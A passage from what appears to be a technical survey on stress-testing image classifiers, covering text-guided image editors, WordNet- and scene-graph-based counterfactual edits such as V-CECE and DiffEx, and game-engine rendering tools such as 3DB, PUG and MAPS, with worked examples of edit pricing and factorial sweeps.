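Instruction editors also struggle with small objects. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 1,889 edits, most of them to objects that covered less than 1% of the picture. It scored each editor from 0 to 100 on following the instruction and on preserving the rest of the picture. Gemini-3-Pro had the best average of the two scores, 65.6, but scored only 49.0 for following instructions. The average is a poor guide because an editor that returned every picture unchanged would presumably score 0 for instructions and 100 for preservation, and its average of 50 would beat seven of the ten editors.

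The editors' failures would distort a classifier test in opposite directions. Bagel-Think often failed to find the target but left the rest of the picture mostly intact. The classifier would then give the same answer as before, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the classifier can handle the change. Gemini-3-Pro more often found the target but altered too much of it, which could change the classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to the requested edit. GPT-Image-1 often made the wrong change and tended to alter other parts of the picture when it couldn't find the target.

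Cropping can help with small objects. To make their reference pictures, Hong and colleagues drew a box around each target by hand, edited an enlarged area around it, and put the result back into the photograph. They allowed up to three further attempts and checked every picture. Of 2,043 source examples, 1,889 reached the final benchmark, which suggests current editors can make most of these changes if a person marks the target.

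### Measuring sensitivity without looking for the boundary

LANCE lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, while latent searches flipped nearly every usable seed. Much of this gap arises because a search is designed to continue until the classifier fails, whereas LANCE only records the two answers. In the swimming pool photograph, a search could have continued from the yellow cap, where the margin was already down to 0.172, and might soon have found a flip.

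Because LANCE chooses its edits without looking at the classifier's scores, it can estimate how often a named change causes errors. The flip rate from a search can't provide that estimate because it rises with the number of attempts, as it did with the colour shifts on CIFAR-10. With five attempts per image in DILLEMA, the average error rate was 47%, but about 75% of the original images had at least one misclassified version. A tester who reported only the worst version of each image would get the higher figure from the same classifier and edits.

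Undirected edits can also reveal features that help the classifier, which a search for errors isn't designed to find. Prabhu and colleagues show two versions of a picture of a boy hanging from a metal bar in a playground. ResNet-50's top prediction is "ski" (23%) when there is snow on the ground and the correct "horizontal bar" (68%) when there isn't.

However, edits written in words are a coarse way to explore a classifier's weaknesses. "Yellow" doesn't specify a shade, so the result can't show how yellow the cap must be before the prediction changes. A caption also leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and some features, such as a subtle fur texture, are hard to put into words. A pipeline that changes one thing at a time would also miss any failure that occurs only when several small changes are combined.

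Prabhu and colleagues describe a method by Luo and colleagues in which the user lists attributes in words and a program searches for the mixture of StyleGAN edits that flips the classifier's prediction, but the user must think of every attribute in advance. Another option is to replace a single word and choose the replacement by its distance from the original concept, which makes the choice more systematic without using the classifier's scores.

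## Choosing edits with a knowledge graph

A street photograph may contain twenty objects, and a language model can suggest hundreds of changes to them. Few of those changes are both small in meaning and sensible in the scene. A knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by named relations such as "husky is a kind of dog", helps a program choose among them. The program can score each change by how far apart the old and new concepts are, then find the set of edits with the lowest total score that turns one scene into another, all before an editor draws anything.

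Much of this research comes from a group at the National Technical University of Athens. Its goal, like that of most work on guided diffusion, is to explain a classifier's answers, so many of the edits are meant to change the correct class.

### Pricing an edit by path length

The rule for scoring edits comes from *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), by Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues. They arrange concepts in a hierarchy, where each link joins a concept to a more general one, and score each replacement by the number of links on the shortest path between the two concepts. In their example, cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals. The path from cat to dog has two links, through "mammal", and the path from cat to ant has four.

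The same rule covers additions and removals. Every path upward ends at a root concept that includes everything. Removing a cat counts as replacing it with the root, which is three links away, and adding a cat also counts as three links. Adding an unspecified animal counts as only one link, because general concepts are nearer the root. A user can change the length of individual links to make some edits count as larger than others.

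For photographs, the usual hierarchy is WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and links each group to broader ones. Its links follow classification, which often differs from appearance. A dolphin looks more like a shark than a bat, but the path from dolphin to bat may be shorter because both are mammals. Swapping two concepts joined by a short path can therefore change the image a lot.

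### Matching the objects in two scenes

When each scene has several objects, the program must decide which old object becomes which new one. Suppose that one street photograph shows a person, a dog and a street light, and another shows a pigeon, a bus and a traffic light. This example uses an invented hierarchy with these branches:

- thing → living thing → person
- thing → living thing → animal → bird → pigeon
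- thing → living thing → animal → mammal → carnivore → dog
- thing → object → vehicle → bus
- thing → object → light → street light or traffic light

Counting links gives the price of every possible edit:

| | Pigeon | Bus | Traffic light | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Dog | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Street light | 7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Add | 4 | 3 | 3 | |

The smallest change, with a value of 2, turns the street light into the traffic light. If the program then made the next smallest change, it would turn the person into the pigeon, for 4. The dog would then have to become the bus, for 8, making the total 14. If the program instead turns the dog into the pigeon and the person into the bus, for 5 each, the total is 12, the lowest of the six possible pairings.

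Ten objects in each scene can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for such assignment problems, finds the pairing that requires the least total change without trying them all. If one scene has more objects than the other, the program adds blank partners, and any object paired with a blank counts as an addition or a removal.

Replacing the person with a bus has an edit distance of 5, the same as removing the person (2) and adding a bus (3), because the path between the two concepts runs through the root. A replacement never has a greater distance than a removal plus an addition. This favours replacements, and Filandrianos and colleagues noticed that their method tended to keep the number of objects constant. However, the distances don't account for size or position, so a replacement could call for a bus the size of a pedestrian, which would look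 absurd.

### Finding a nearby photograph in another class

The second scene in these comparisons is a real photograph that the classifier assigns to a different class. Filandrianos and colleagues look for pairs in which a small set of edits goes with a large change in the classifier's output. In one pair from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, the classifier called the first picture "bedroom" and the second "playhouse". The second picture's list of objects differed from the first's only by the addition of a child. The second photograph also showed a bedroom, so the search found an error on a real photograph without generating any images. But the two bedrooms must have differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that the child caused the error.

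Adding up edits over many pairs can reveal more general patterns in the classifier's behavior. The importance of a concept is the number of times the edits add it, minus the number of times they remove it, divided by the number of photographs. For the class "computer room", the edits often added people but never computers. Filandrianos and colleagues suspected a bug in their program, but then found that most of the photographs the classifier put in this class showed people working in laboratory-like rooms without computers.

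Filandrianos and colleagues also tested the method on rendered pictures of coloured shapes, where they knew the classifier's bias in advance. In the training pictures for one class, the large cube was always grey. Adding something grey and adding a large grey cube ranked near the top among edits leading to that class, as expected. This is good evidence that the method can find a simple bias when the object labels are complete. Few collections of photographs have such labels, and the researchers name this as the method's main drawback.

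### V-CECE, step by step

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) added an image editor, so a program could make the edits to the original photograph and test them one at a time. The method uses only the classifier's predictions and needs no extra training.

1. **List the concepts.** The program reads the object labels that come with the photograph. For an unlabelled photograph, an object detector would have to supply them, and any object it missed or misnamed would distort the later steps.
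2. **Compute the edits.** The program finds the closest photograph in the target class, using WordNet prices and the Hungarian algorithm. An infinite price rules out any edit that makes no practical sense.
3. **Put them in order.** In the local method, a vision-language model looks at the current picture and picks one of the remaining edits. In the global method, the edits that most often lead to the target class across the whole collection come first. A combined method uses only the edits for this photograph but takes them in the global order.
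4. **Make one edit.** For an addition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet names an existing object for the new one to appear in front of, such as a wall for a painting. For a removal, it names what is probably behind the object. A detector and a segmentation model mark the area, and Stable Diffusion repaints it along with a narrow margin.
5. **Query the classifier.** If its answer has changed to the target class, the program stops. Otherwise it returns to the edited picture and makes another edit, until none remain.

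Choosing one edit at a time helps avoid contradictions, such as putting a blanket on a couch that a later edit will remove. Planning the whole sequence in advance can also avoid them. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) has a language model write all the instructions at once, but forbids later instructions from mentioning the attributes of an object that an earlier one removed.

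Spanos and colleagues say that making all the listed edits is guaranteed to change the predicted class, because the edits produce the same set of objects as in a photograph that the classifier already puts in the target class. This guarantee doesn't hold for edited pictures, which can contain the same objects as that photograph and still look quite different from it. In the driving test below, up to 19% of attempts failed to change the predicted class, depending on the classifier and the order of the edits.

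### How many edits each classifier needed

The main test used scenes from BDD100K, a set of photographs taken from cars, edited from "stop" to "move". The classifiers included three convolutional networks (DenseNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet) and a Swin Transformer. Spanos and colleagues also had Claude models classify each picture seven times and took the majority answer. In a survey, 31 people marked where the right answer changed in sequences of edited pictures and judged whether the final picture was free of severe artifacts.

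The first column of figures gives the range over the three ways of ordering the edits. The other columns cover only the pictures in the survey.

| Classifier | Average edits, full test | Average edits, survey | Edits needed according to people | Final pictures without severe artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 4.8–5.4 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 60% |
| ConvNeXt | 4.9–5.9 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 34% |
| EfficientNet | 3.8–4.1 | 6.0 | 2.7 | 30% |
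| Swin | 4.7–5.4 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.1–3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.4–3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.0–3.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 3.8–4.4 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 70% |

In one photograph, a car blocked the road. After the editor removed it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer to "move", as people thought it should. DenseNet changed its answer only after six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building.

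Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models classify scenes using concepts much as people do, while the other networks rely on features that are hard to express as concepts. For a tester, the most useful pictures are those in the middle of a sequence, where the classifier still wrongly outputs "stop" after people would have switched to "move". In the example, DenseNet switched to the correct answer five edits late.

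The evidence for a general gap is weaker than the table suggests. On Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects and relations, the gap disappeared. ResNet18, a small convolutional network, needed 2.5 to 2.6 edits, while Claude 3 Haiku needed 2.1 to 2.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.7 to 3.0. The Claude models were also prompted to pay attention to the meaning of the scene.

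Damage from the editor could explain some of the delay on driving scenes. If removing a car leaves a smear in the road, the smear may cause a network to keep predicting "stop". Each further edit can add more damage, so classifiers that need many edits will also be tested on the most damaged pictures. Repainting an irrelevant patch of each photograph would help separate the effect of the editor from that of the missing car. Spanos and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and newer editors from 2026 would probably leave fewer traces.

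They also argue that the edits that worked on the other networks were less consistent, involving more concepts with none dominant. The most important concept scored 0.23 for DenseNet, 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning. But the two groups overlap on this measure, since Claude 3 Haiku also scored 0.23, and more concepts had some importance for it (39) than for DenseNet (35).

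It can still suggest specific tests. For Claude 3 Haiku, removing roadside vegetation was among the most common edits on the way from "stop" to "move". A tester could remove the plants but leave the car that blocks the road. The correct answer would still be "stop", so a change to "move" would be an error.

### Why relations matter

A list of objects leaves out how the objects are related. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates safe from unsafe riders. Two photographs may both contain a man, a bike and a helmet, though the man wears the helmet in only one. The lists are identical, so the matching method finds nothing to edit. Lists can also omit the number of objects, so a photograph of one cyclist gets the same description as a photograph of dozens.

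A scene graph keeps this information by using a node for each object and a named link for each relation, such as "man on bike" and "man wearing helmet". The edit between the two photographs is then a single added link, "wearing". Each addition, removal or replacement of a node or link has a weight, and the graph edit distance is the lowest total weight of the changes that turn one graph into the other. Dimitriou and colleagues take these weights from WordNet too.

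This distance is much harder to compute than the matching of two lists with the smallest total, because pairing the man in one picture with a woman in the other also affects which of their links can match. In a list, each pair of objects adds a fixed amount to the total, however the other objects are paired. The graph problem is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

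Dimitriou and colleagues therefore compute approximate distances for a sample of pairs and train a graph neural network on them. The network turns each scene graph into a list of numbers, and similar graphs should get similar lists. Finding the nearest graph in another class then takes a few hundredths of a second. The network only roughly approximates the slower calculation, and their first choices matched 25% of the time on a densely annotated part of Visual Genome. Training on the same data took 86% as long as calculating every distance.

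On photographs of birds, the graph method found counterfactuals that needed 10.5 edits on average, compared with 11.7 for an earlier method based on sets of concepts. When 33 volunteers compared the photographs chosen by the two methods, they preferred the graph method's in 49% of cases and the other's in 19%, and had no preference in the rest. On Visual Genome, the two methods needed almost the same number of edits on average, with 12.1 and 12.2 on the dense part and 19.7 for both on a random part. This suggests that the objects alone lead to much the same answer for many everyday scenes, although relations are essential in the helmet example.

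Dimitriou and colleagues retrieve real photographs instead of generating new ones, which avoids artifacts. They also tried graphs that a program extracted from unlabelled photographs of drivers and pedestrians. The most common edits were mostly sensible, such as adding a helmet to a head. Some edits were vague because of errors in the extracted graphs.

### Drawing from a scene graph

To test the missing helmet directly, an editor must redraw the photograph from the altered graph. *VENUS* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) does this without training a new model. A vision-language model extracts up to 15 relations from the photograph, and the user or the model changes some of them. The program turns the unchanged relations into a description of the background and uses that description to invert the photograph. It then adds the new relations and generates the edited picture.

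On EditVal, a test of image editors, VENUS made the requested change in 32% of cases, compared with 53% for SGEdit, an earlier graph-based editor. VENUS kept the pictures closer to the originals and took 20 to 30 seconds for each, compared with 6 to 10 minutes for SGEdit. Vo and colleagues attribute the lower success rate partly to EditVal's varied image sizes and its emphasis on exact positions. Edits that involve several elements are also a weak point, and *SimGraph* (2026) reports trouble changing a man's outfit while keeping his board and the water intact.

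Some edits should also change other parts of the scene. If sunshine becomes rain, for example, the pavement should look wet. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) gives a vision-language model a list of the concepts in a picture and how they influence one another. The model works out what else the edit would alter, and a diffusion editor draws those changes too. This makes the picture more coherent, but a tester can no longer attribute a flipped prediction to a single change.

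These difficulties largely disappear when the original picture was made from a scene graph. *VICO* (2026) uses CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes with simple shapes. It edits the scene graph, renders the scene again and recalculates the answer from the new graph, which ensures that the label is correct. A scene graph of a real photograph is never complete enough for this method.

A generator can also make new pictures from scene graphs without starting from a photograph. *Neuro-Symbolic Scene Graph Conditioning for Synthetic Image Dataset Generation* (Savazzi, Lomurno and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to produce extra training data for a model that finds relations in photographs. The generator is Stable Diffusion with SGAdapter, an added component that connects each word of the description to the relation it belongs to.

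When trained only on real photographs, the model found 17.6% of the labelled relations within its 100 best guesses for each picture. Adding 20,000 pictures from plain Stable Diffusion raised this to 17.9%, and adding pictures from the best graph-based version raised it to 20.6%. The average gains over three limits on the number of guesses were 0.36 and 2.59 percentage points, respectively. The graph-based pictures looked worse but helped more, because they kept objects apart and followed the stated relations more closely.

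The graph may not account for the whole improvement, because Savazzi and colleagues had trained SGAdapter on Visual Genome, which also supplied the test photographs. A version without the masks that tie words to relations still gained 1.77 points. The generated pictures were also poor substitutes for real ones. A model trained only on pictures from the best graph-based version found 1.5% of the relations, while one trained only on pictures from plain Stable Diffusion found 1.9%.

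The generator couldn't draw every relation in the graph. When its pictures were added to the real ones for training, success on "using" fell from 12.6% to zero, and success on "eating" fell from 8.9% to 2.0%. A large training set can still be useful if some of its pictures are wrong. In a test set, though, if a picture that should show someone eating shows a person beside a plate, the generator's mistake may be counted as the classifier's.

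### Attribute hierarchies made by a language model

WordNet relates whole objects, but a tester may need to vary their details, such as the shape of a beak. In *Explaining in Diffusion*, Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024) use a vision-language model to build a hierarchy of such details from a few sample pictures and examples of the desired output. For birds, one branch runs from "beak" to "beak shape" to "hooked". Their method, DiffEx, then searches this hierarchy for the attributes that most affect a classifier.

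In the published version, from 2025, Kazimi and colleagues define the influence of an attribute as

influence = |average score after the edit − average score before it|

where the averages cover a set of sample photographs. The program scores the broadest groups first and keeps a fixed number of the strongest. It expands each of these into more specific attributes, keeps those with more influence than the attribute they came from, and continues down the hierarchy. This is a form of beam search, and it avoids testing every combination.

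The search can overlook some attributes. If glasses raise a score by 2 on half of the photographs and lower it by 2 on the rest, the average change is zero. Averaging the size of each change, ignoring its direction, would reveal the effect. The search can also miss a specific attribute if its broader group has little effect and the program drops the whole branch. It can't find anything that the vision-language model left out, which Kazimi and colleagues consider a particular risk in specialised fields.

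DiffEx found that adding a collar made a classifier of cats and dogs much more likely to label an image "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in its training photographs. A cat with a collar is still a cat, so changing its label to "dog" would be an error. DiffEx also found that some attributes mattered mainly in combination. On one face, changing the lip colour or the eye makeup alone barely affected an age classifier, but changing both greatly raised its score for "young".

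The edits themselves were less convincing. Fifty people rated them, on average, 3.4 out of 5 for birds and 3.7 for faces, and about 3.2 for leaving the rest of the image unchanged. Some of the measured influence may therefore come from unintended changes.

A second survey asked 35 people to name the attribute that had changed in pictures of birds. They were right 88% of the time with DiffEx, 77% with StylEx (an earlier GAN-based method) and 53% with Grad-CAM's heat maps. But the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, so its score mostly reflects people reading the label.

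DiffEx ranks attributes by their effect on the classifier. It has no equivalent of the weights that WordNet gives to edits, so it doesn't favour small ones. It also doesn't separate relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. Stripes, which ranked first for a classifier of wild cats, are a sensible clue to the species, but a pet's collar is irrelevant. A person still has to pick out the attributes that shouldn't change the classifier's answer.

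## Rendering test images in a game engine

A game engine renders an image from a description of the scene, which lists the objects, their positions, the lights and the camera. A tester can change one entry, such as a teapot's position, and render the scene again with the other entries unchanged. An image editor has to infer from the pixels where the teapot ends and the table begins, and it may alter both. The drawback of using a game engine is that the seed image is usually a render instead of a photograph.

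### From a 3D model to a labelled picture

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, write a renderer as a function R with five inputs:

image = R(V, T, B, C, L)

V is the object's mesh, a surface made of small triangles whose corners have 3D coordinates. T holds the textures, flat pictures that the program wraps around the mesh to give it colour. Newer engines use materials, which also specify how rough or metallic a surface is. B is the background, C the camera and L the lighting. The renderer calculates which surface is visible at each pixel and how much light that surface sends towards the camera.

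The program turns the object by multiplying the coordinates of every corner by a rotation matrix, and moves it by adding the same shift to each corner. The game engines Unreal Engine and Unity can do this, as can Blender, a modelling program for artists.

The tester knows an object's label because they chose its mesh. The engine can also output which pixels belong to each object. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test framework for Unreal Engine 5, also computes how much of an object is hidden behind something else or outside the frame. However, knowing what is in the scene doesn't guarantee that the image is valid. For example, a person might not recognise a school bus that is so close that its yellow paint fills the frame.

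### Searching for bad poses

Alcorn and colleagues placed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic against a plain background and chose their positions and rotations at random. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, correctly classified a median of 3.09% of the renders per object. Its accuracy was 83.23% on 36 ordinary views of each object, so the 3D models were recognisable.

The 3% figure depends heavily on the mix of poses, which differs from how buses appear on real roads. Every rotation was equally likely, and distances ranged from right at the camera to so far away that an object covered few pixels. Correct answers were concentrated among objects near the camera.

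Another test started from poses that the classifier got right and replaced one number at a time. A new pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards) caused an error in 83% of cases, and a new sideways position in 42%. The smallest change in pitch that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees. The classifier may have only just got some of the starting poses right, so a bus seen squarely from the front may still be recognised after an 8-degree tilt.

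A program can also search for a pose that makes the classifier choose a particular wrong class. Standard renderers don't supply gradients, so the program estimates them. It raises one pose number slightly, lowers it slightly, renders both versions and divides the difference in the classifier's loss by the difference in the number. Alcorn and colleagues used nine numbers, three for position and two for each of the three rotation angles, so each step took 18 renders. Their targets were the wrong classes that had already come up most often for each object. After 100 steps, the search reached the target class in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

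AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These high rates are not very informative, because a pretrained AlexNet got 99.67% of random poses wrong anyway. The overlap in wrong labels is more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors and ResNet-50 in 27.7%, far more than chance would produce among 1,000 classes.

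### 3DB and factors in combination

Later tools let testers vary more than pose. *AI Playground* (2020) is an open-source Unreal tool that captures the same scene with different lighting or coarser meshes, so that testers can see how much each image property matters to a model. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) is a general debugging framework built on Blender. The user supplies meshes and surroundings and lists the properties to vary, which 3DB calls controls. A search policy picks combinations of settings, Blender renders them, and the program records the classifier's prediction for each image.

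Leclerc and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on 3D models of objects from 16 ImageNet classes. When they replaced the objects' textures with animal skins, the classifier's accuracy fell by 90% to 95% on images it had previously classified correctly. They also rendered a coffee mug in 408 photographed surroundings. The classifier did best with skies, fields and mountains, and worst with indoor and city scenes, where mugs are more common. The best backgrounds were usually plain and the worst were cluttered, so clutter seems to have mattered more than an unlikely setting.

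Combining controls revealed failures that testing each control separately would have missed. The classifier usually recognised an orange at double size, but not in one sunlit mountain scene. Leclerc and colleagues also noticed that accuracy on the mug fell when its inside was visible, and suspected that the classifier associated mugs with coffee. They wrote a control that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee. From a fixed viewpoint, the classifier gave the same label for all the mixtures only 20.7% of the time. It tended to label the mug a "bucket" when the mixture had more water, and a "cup" or "pill bottle" when it had more milk.

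The mug was already difficult for ResNet-18, which recognised only 13.4% of its renders even in easy poses on a white background, compared with 42% of ImageNet's photographs of mugs. An unstable prediction may change for many reasons, so the liquid experiment is good evidence that the model is sensitive to changes in the liquid, but weaker evidence that coffee makes a mug recognisable.

### PUG

Researchers at Meta and in Montreal made the reference collection for this kind of test and described it in *PUG* (2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics. They loaded 3D models, both purchased and public, into Unreal Engine and compiled each environment into a program that accepts instructions from Python. Rendering one 512 × 512 image took about a second on one graphics processor.

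The PUG collection has four parts, including PUG: Animals, which contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations, 215,040 images in all. PUG: SPAR (43,560 images) tests whether vision-language models can tell where animals are and what they look like, and PUG: AR4T (about 250,000 images) is for training such models.

PUG: ImageNet is the part of PUG meant for testing ordinary classifiers. It uses 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes and varies one factor at a time, across 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 7 light intensities, 18 camera orientations and 18 object orientations. This gives 88,328 images, or 122 per model. Rendering every combination would have required more than 9 million images per model.

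The table shows the percentage accuracy of five of the 11 classifiers tested. ViT is a family of transformer-based classifiers. Camera yaw means moving the view left or right.

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Camera yaw | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin-B | 83.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
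| ViT-B, pretrained on 21,000 classes | 84.3 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 52.3 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

ViT-B was slightly more accurate than Swin-B on photographs but less accurate on every factor, by about 12 to 20 points in the columns shown. CLIP was 13 points behind ViT-L on photographs but level with it on camera yaw. Across the 11 classifiers, accuracy on photographs had no statistically significant relation to accuracy on the renders, although 11 is a small sample for detecting one.

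The comparisons between classifiers are more reliable than the absolute figures. Accuracy was far lower than on photographs for every factor, so some of the loss may come from the 3D models or the rendering style. The figures in the light column also depend on how dark and how bright the settings were. Without people's answers on the same pictures, it's unclear how much of the error behind a 4% accuracy is due to the classifier.

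*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (2025) reuses PUG images, dividing them so that combinations such as a penguin in a desert appear only in the test set. Gutbier (2025), in *Design and Implementation of an Unreal Engine 5 Plugin*, found that PUG's released Python code was incomplete and that the engine side was missing, so other testers could download the images but not easily make new ones.

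### Engine tests from 2025 and 2026

Gutbier wrote a replacement and rendered 86,016 images of seven ImageNet classes, covering every combination of 28 meshes, 8 backgrounds, 6 materials, 4 light colours, 8 camera positions, and fog or no fog. The best classifier got 37.5% of the images right. Changing the material shifted accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, the viewpoint by more than 30, and the background by 10. Fog improved accuracy, presumably because it hid clutter, which is consistent with the result for 3DB's mug.

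*Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) tests newer models on images rendered in Unreal Engine 5. These models, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from unlabelled images, did much better than ResNet-50 but still had trouble with views from above. The paper also tests the models on PUG: ImageNet and several collections of photographs. The models ranked in a similar order on the new renders and on other collections of unusual images, but their order on collections resembling ImageNet was less similar.

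Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) covered far more classes in *MAPS*, with 2,618 meshes from 560 ImageNet classes. Their Blender program varies nine numbers, which control the camera, the lighting and the colour of a plain background. To check that each mesh was usable, they searched for any settings at which a classifier recognised it. The classifier ViT-B/16 recognised 2,605 of them. All three classifiers they used failed to recognise five long objects, including a bullet train, until the camera moved closer.

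They then rendered 5,000 pictures of each mesh from 100 classes and tested 20 classifiers. For each classifier and mesh, they fitted a formula that predicts the margin from the nine settings. Camera distance had the largest effect on average, with greater distances lowering the margin. Very high and very low camera angles also lowered it disproportionately. Part of the distance effect is probably unavoidable, since a distant object shows less detail and is harder for anyone to recognise, so the differences between classifiers are more interesting. For example, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet had similar overall accuracy but reacted differently to the brightness of the light and the strength of the background colour.

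Researchers also use game engines to test other vision models. *SpaRRTa* (2026) scatters objects around Unreal scenes to test whether models represent the objects' relative positions. Ma and colleagues searched for camera positions at which Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, performed poorly. Their program samples a position from a bell-shaped distribution, compares the model's outline with the engine's exact one, and shifts the distribution towards positions where the two overlap less. They show failures on common objects in simple scenes, but one can't tell from such examples how often these failures occur.

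### Working through a sweep

In a sweep, the tester chooses a few settings for each factor and renders every combination. Suppose a tester has one model of a teapot and chooses four rotations, three lights and four backgrounds. That makes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 renders, which would take under a minute at PUG's speed. Suppose also that the classifier gets 12 of them wrong.

| Factor | Errors at each setting | F |
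|---|---|---|
| Rotation (12 renders each) | spout left 0, spout towards camera 6, spout right 1, handle towards camera 5 | 4.7 |
| Background (12 each) | plain 1, kitchen 6, street 3, forest 2 | 2.2 |
| Light (16 each) | bright 4, medium 3, dim 5 | 0.3 |

Each row shows a different breakdown of the same 12 errors. Error rates range from 0% to 50% across the rotations but only from 19% to 31% across the lights, so for this teapot, rotation affects the error rate more than lighting does.

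The F statistic, from analysis of variance, divides the variation between the averages for a factor's settings by the variation among renders with the same setting. A value near or below 1 is no sign that the factor has an effect. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) applies this analysis to the model's loss instead of counting errors. In one test, Sarkar trained a model on simple generated scenes that varied too little, with background clutter fixed at one level. Clutter had an F of 89.8, by far the highest of the six factors.

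A table of single factors can still mislead. The kitchen causes errors in only two views, as the next table shows by counting errors out of three lights, but the single-factor table makes the kitchen look difficult overall.

| | Plain | Kitchen | Street | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spout left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spout towards camera | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Spout right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Handle towards camera | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

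In the kitchen, the classifier makes no errors when the teapot is side-on, but it fails under every light when the spout or handle points at the camera. A smaller sweep in the style of PUG: ImageNet would start with the spout on the left, a plain background and medium light, and change one factor at a time. It would need only nine renders, but it would find no errors if the single error on the plain background occurred in dim light.

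Rendering every combination of settings soon becomes impractical. Nine factors with ten settings each would take a billion renders. Galella and colleagues instead used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are renders and uses each slice once. Sarkar suggests fractional designs, which render a balanced selection of the combinations. In an example with five factors of two settings each, this takes 8 renders instead of 32. But with 8 renders, the effect of a single factor can't be distinguished from the joint effects of pairs of other factors, and separating them takes 16.

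One teapot mesh also can't represent all teapots. An error that seems to come from the viewpoint may come from an unusual handle, so a tester should repeat the sweep with several meshes before attributing the error to the viewpoint.

### Bringing renders closer to photographs

**Pasting a rendered object into a photograph.** Alcorn and colleagues took photographs from the internet, painted out the object in Photoshop, and replaced it with a render in a matching pose. They made 116 pairs of original and composite, and thought that most of the composites would pass as real if seen alone. This method gives the tester a real background and still lets them turn the object. But the engine no longer renders the whole scene, so shadows, scale and sharpness may not match, and the classifier may react to the edge where the render meets the photograph. 3DB reduces the lighting problem by using photographed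 panoramas as both the background and the light source.

A tester can measure the effect of pasting separately. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) compares each classifier's number of correct answers on 800 original images and 800 check images, and excludes any classifier whose two counts differ by more than 8. This strictly limits the overall effect, but pasting could still make some wrong answers right and an equal number of right answers wrong.

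A tester can make a 3D copy of something that a camera has recorded, then move the virtual camera. Galella and colleagues describe ViewFool, from 2022, which did this for 100 objects and searched for viewpoints that fooled a classifier. It used neural radiance fields, which are networks that learn from photographs how an object looks from any direction. Virtual KITTI 2 uses the Unity engine to copy five street scenes from KITTI, a collection of driving footage.

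A digital copy of a real scene lets the tester compare the original view with the real photograph and test what would have happened if the camera had been a metre to the left. However, the tester no longer has exact knowledge of the object, because the program has to guess at surfaces that the photographs don't show. Leclerc and colleagues scanned some objects and a room so that they could later repeat their tests with real photographs. They found that scans often record a reflection as part of the object's colour, so the reflection wrongly stays in place when the virtual camera moves.

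Videos that circle a real object avoid both problems. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses such videos alongside rendered objects. The videos show real changes of viewpoint, but only along the filmed path.

**Passing the render through a diffusion model.** The program adds some noise to the render and lets a diffusion model remove it, which can make flat, plastic-looking surfaces look more photographic. The engine can supply exact outlines and depths to guide the model. The process may reduce rendering artifacts, though the diffusion model can add its own. It also weakens the engine's main guarantee, that only the intended property changes between images. If two renders differ only in their light, the diffusion model may give the dog slightly different fur in each, and with enough noise it could change the breed.

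*A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) shows how to check whether images enhanced for realism still match the engine's labels. The check runs segmentation and detection models on the enhanced images and compares their output with the engine's original annotations. Good agreement suggests that cars and roads have stayed where they were. It gives little evidence about finer distinctions, since the two test sets have only 15 and 5 object categories, while ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog. Poor agreement could also come from errors made by the checking model.

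### Choosing between an engine and an editor

| | Game engine | Generative editor |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact settings, such as a 10-degree turn | An instruction that the editor may follow only partly |
| Label | Known from the mesh, if the object is recognisable | Needs checking after each edit |
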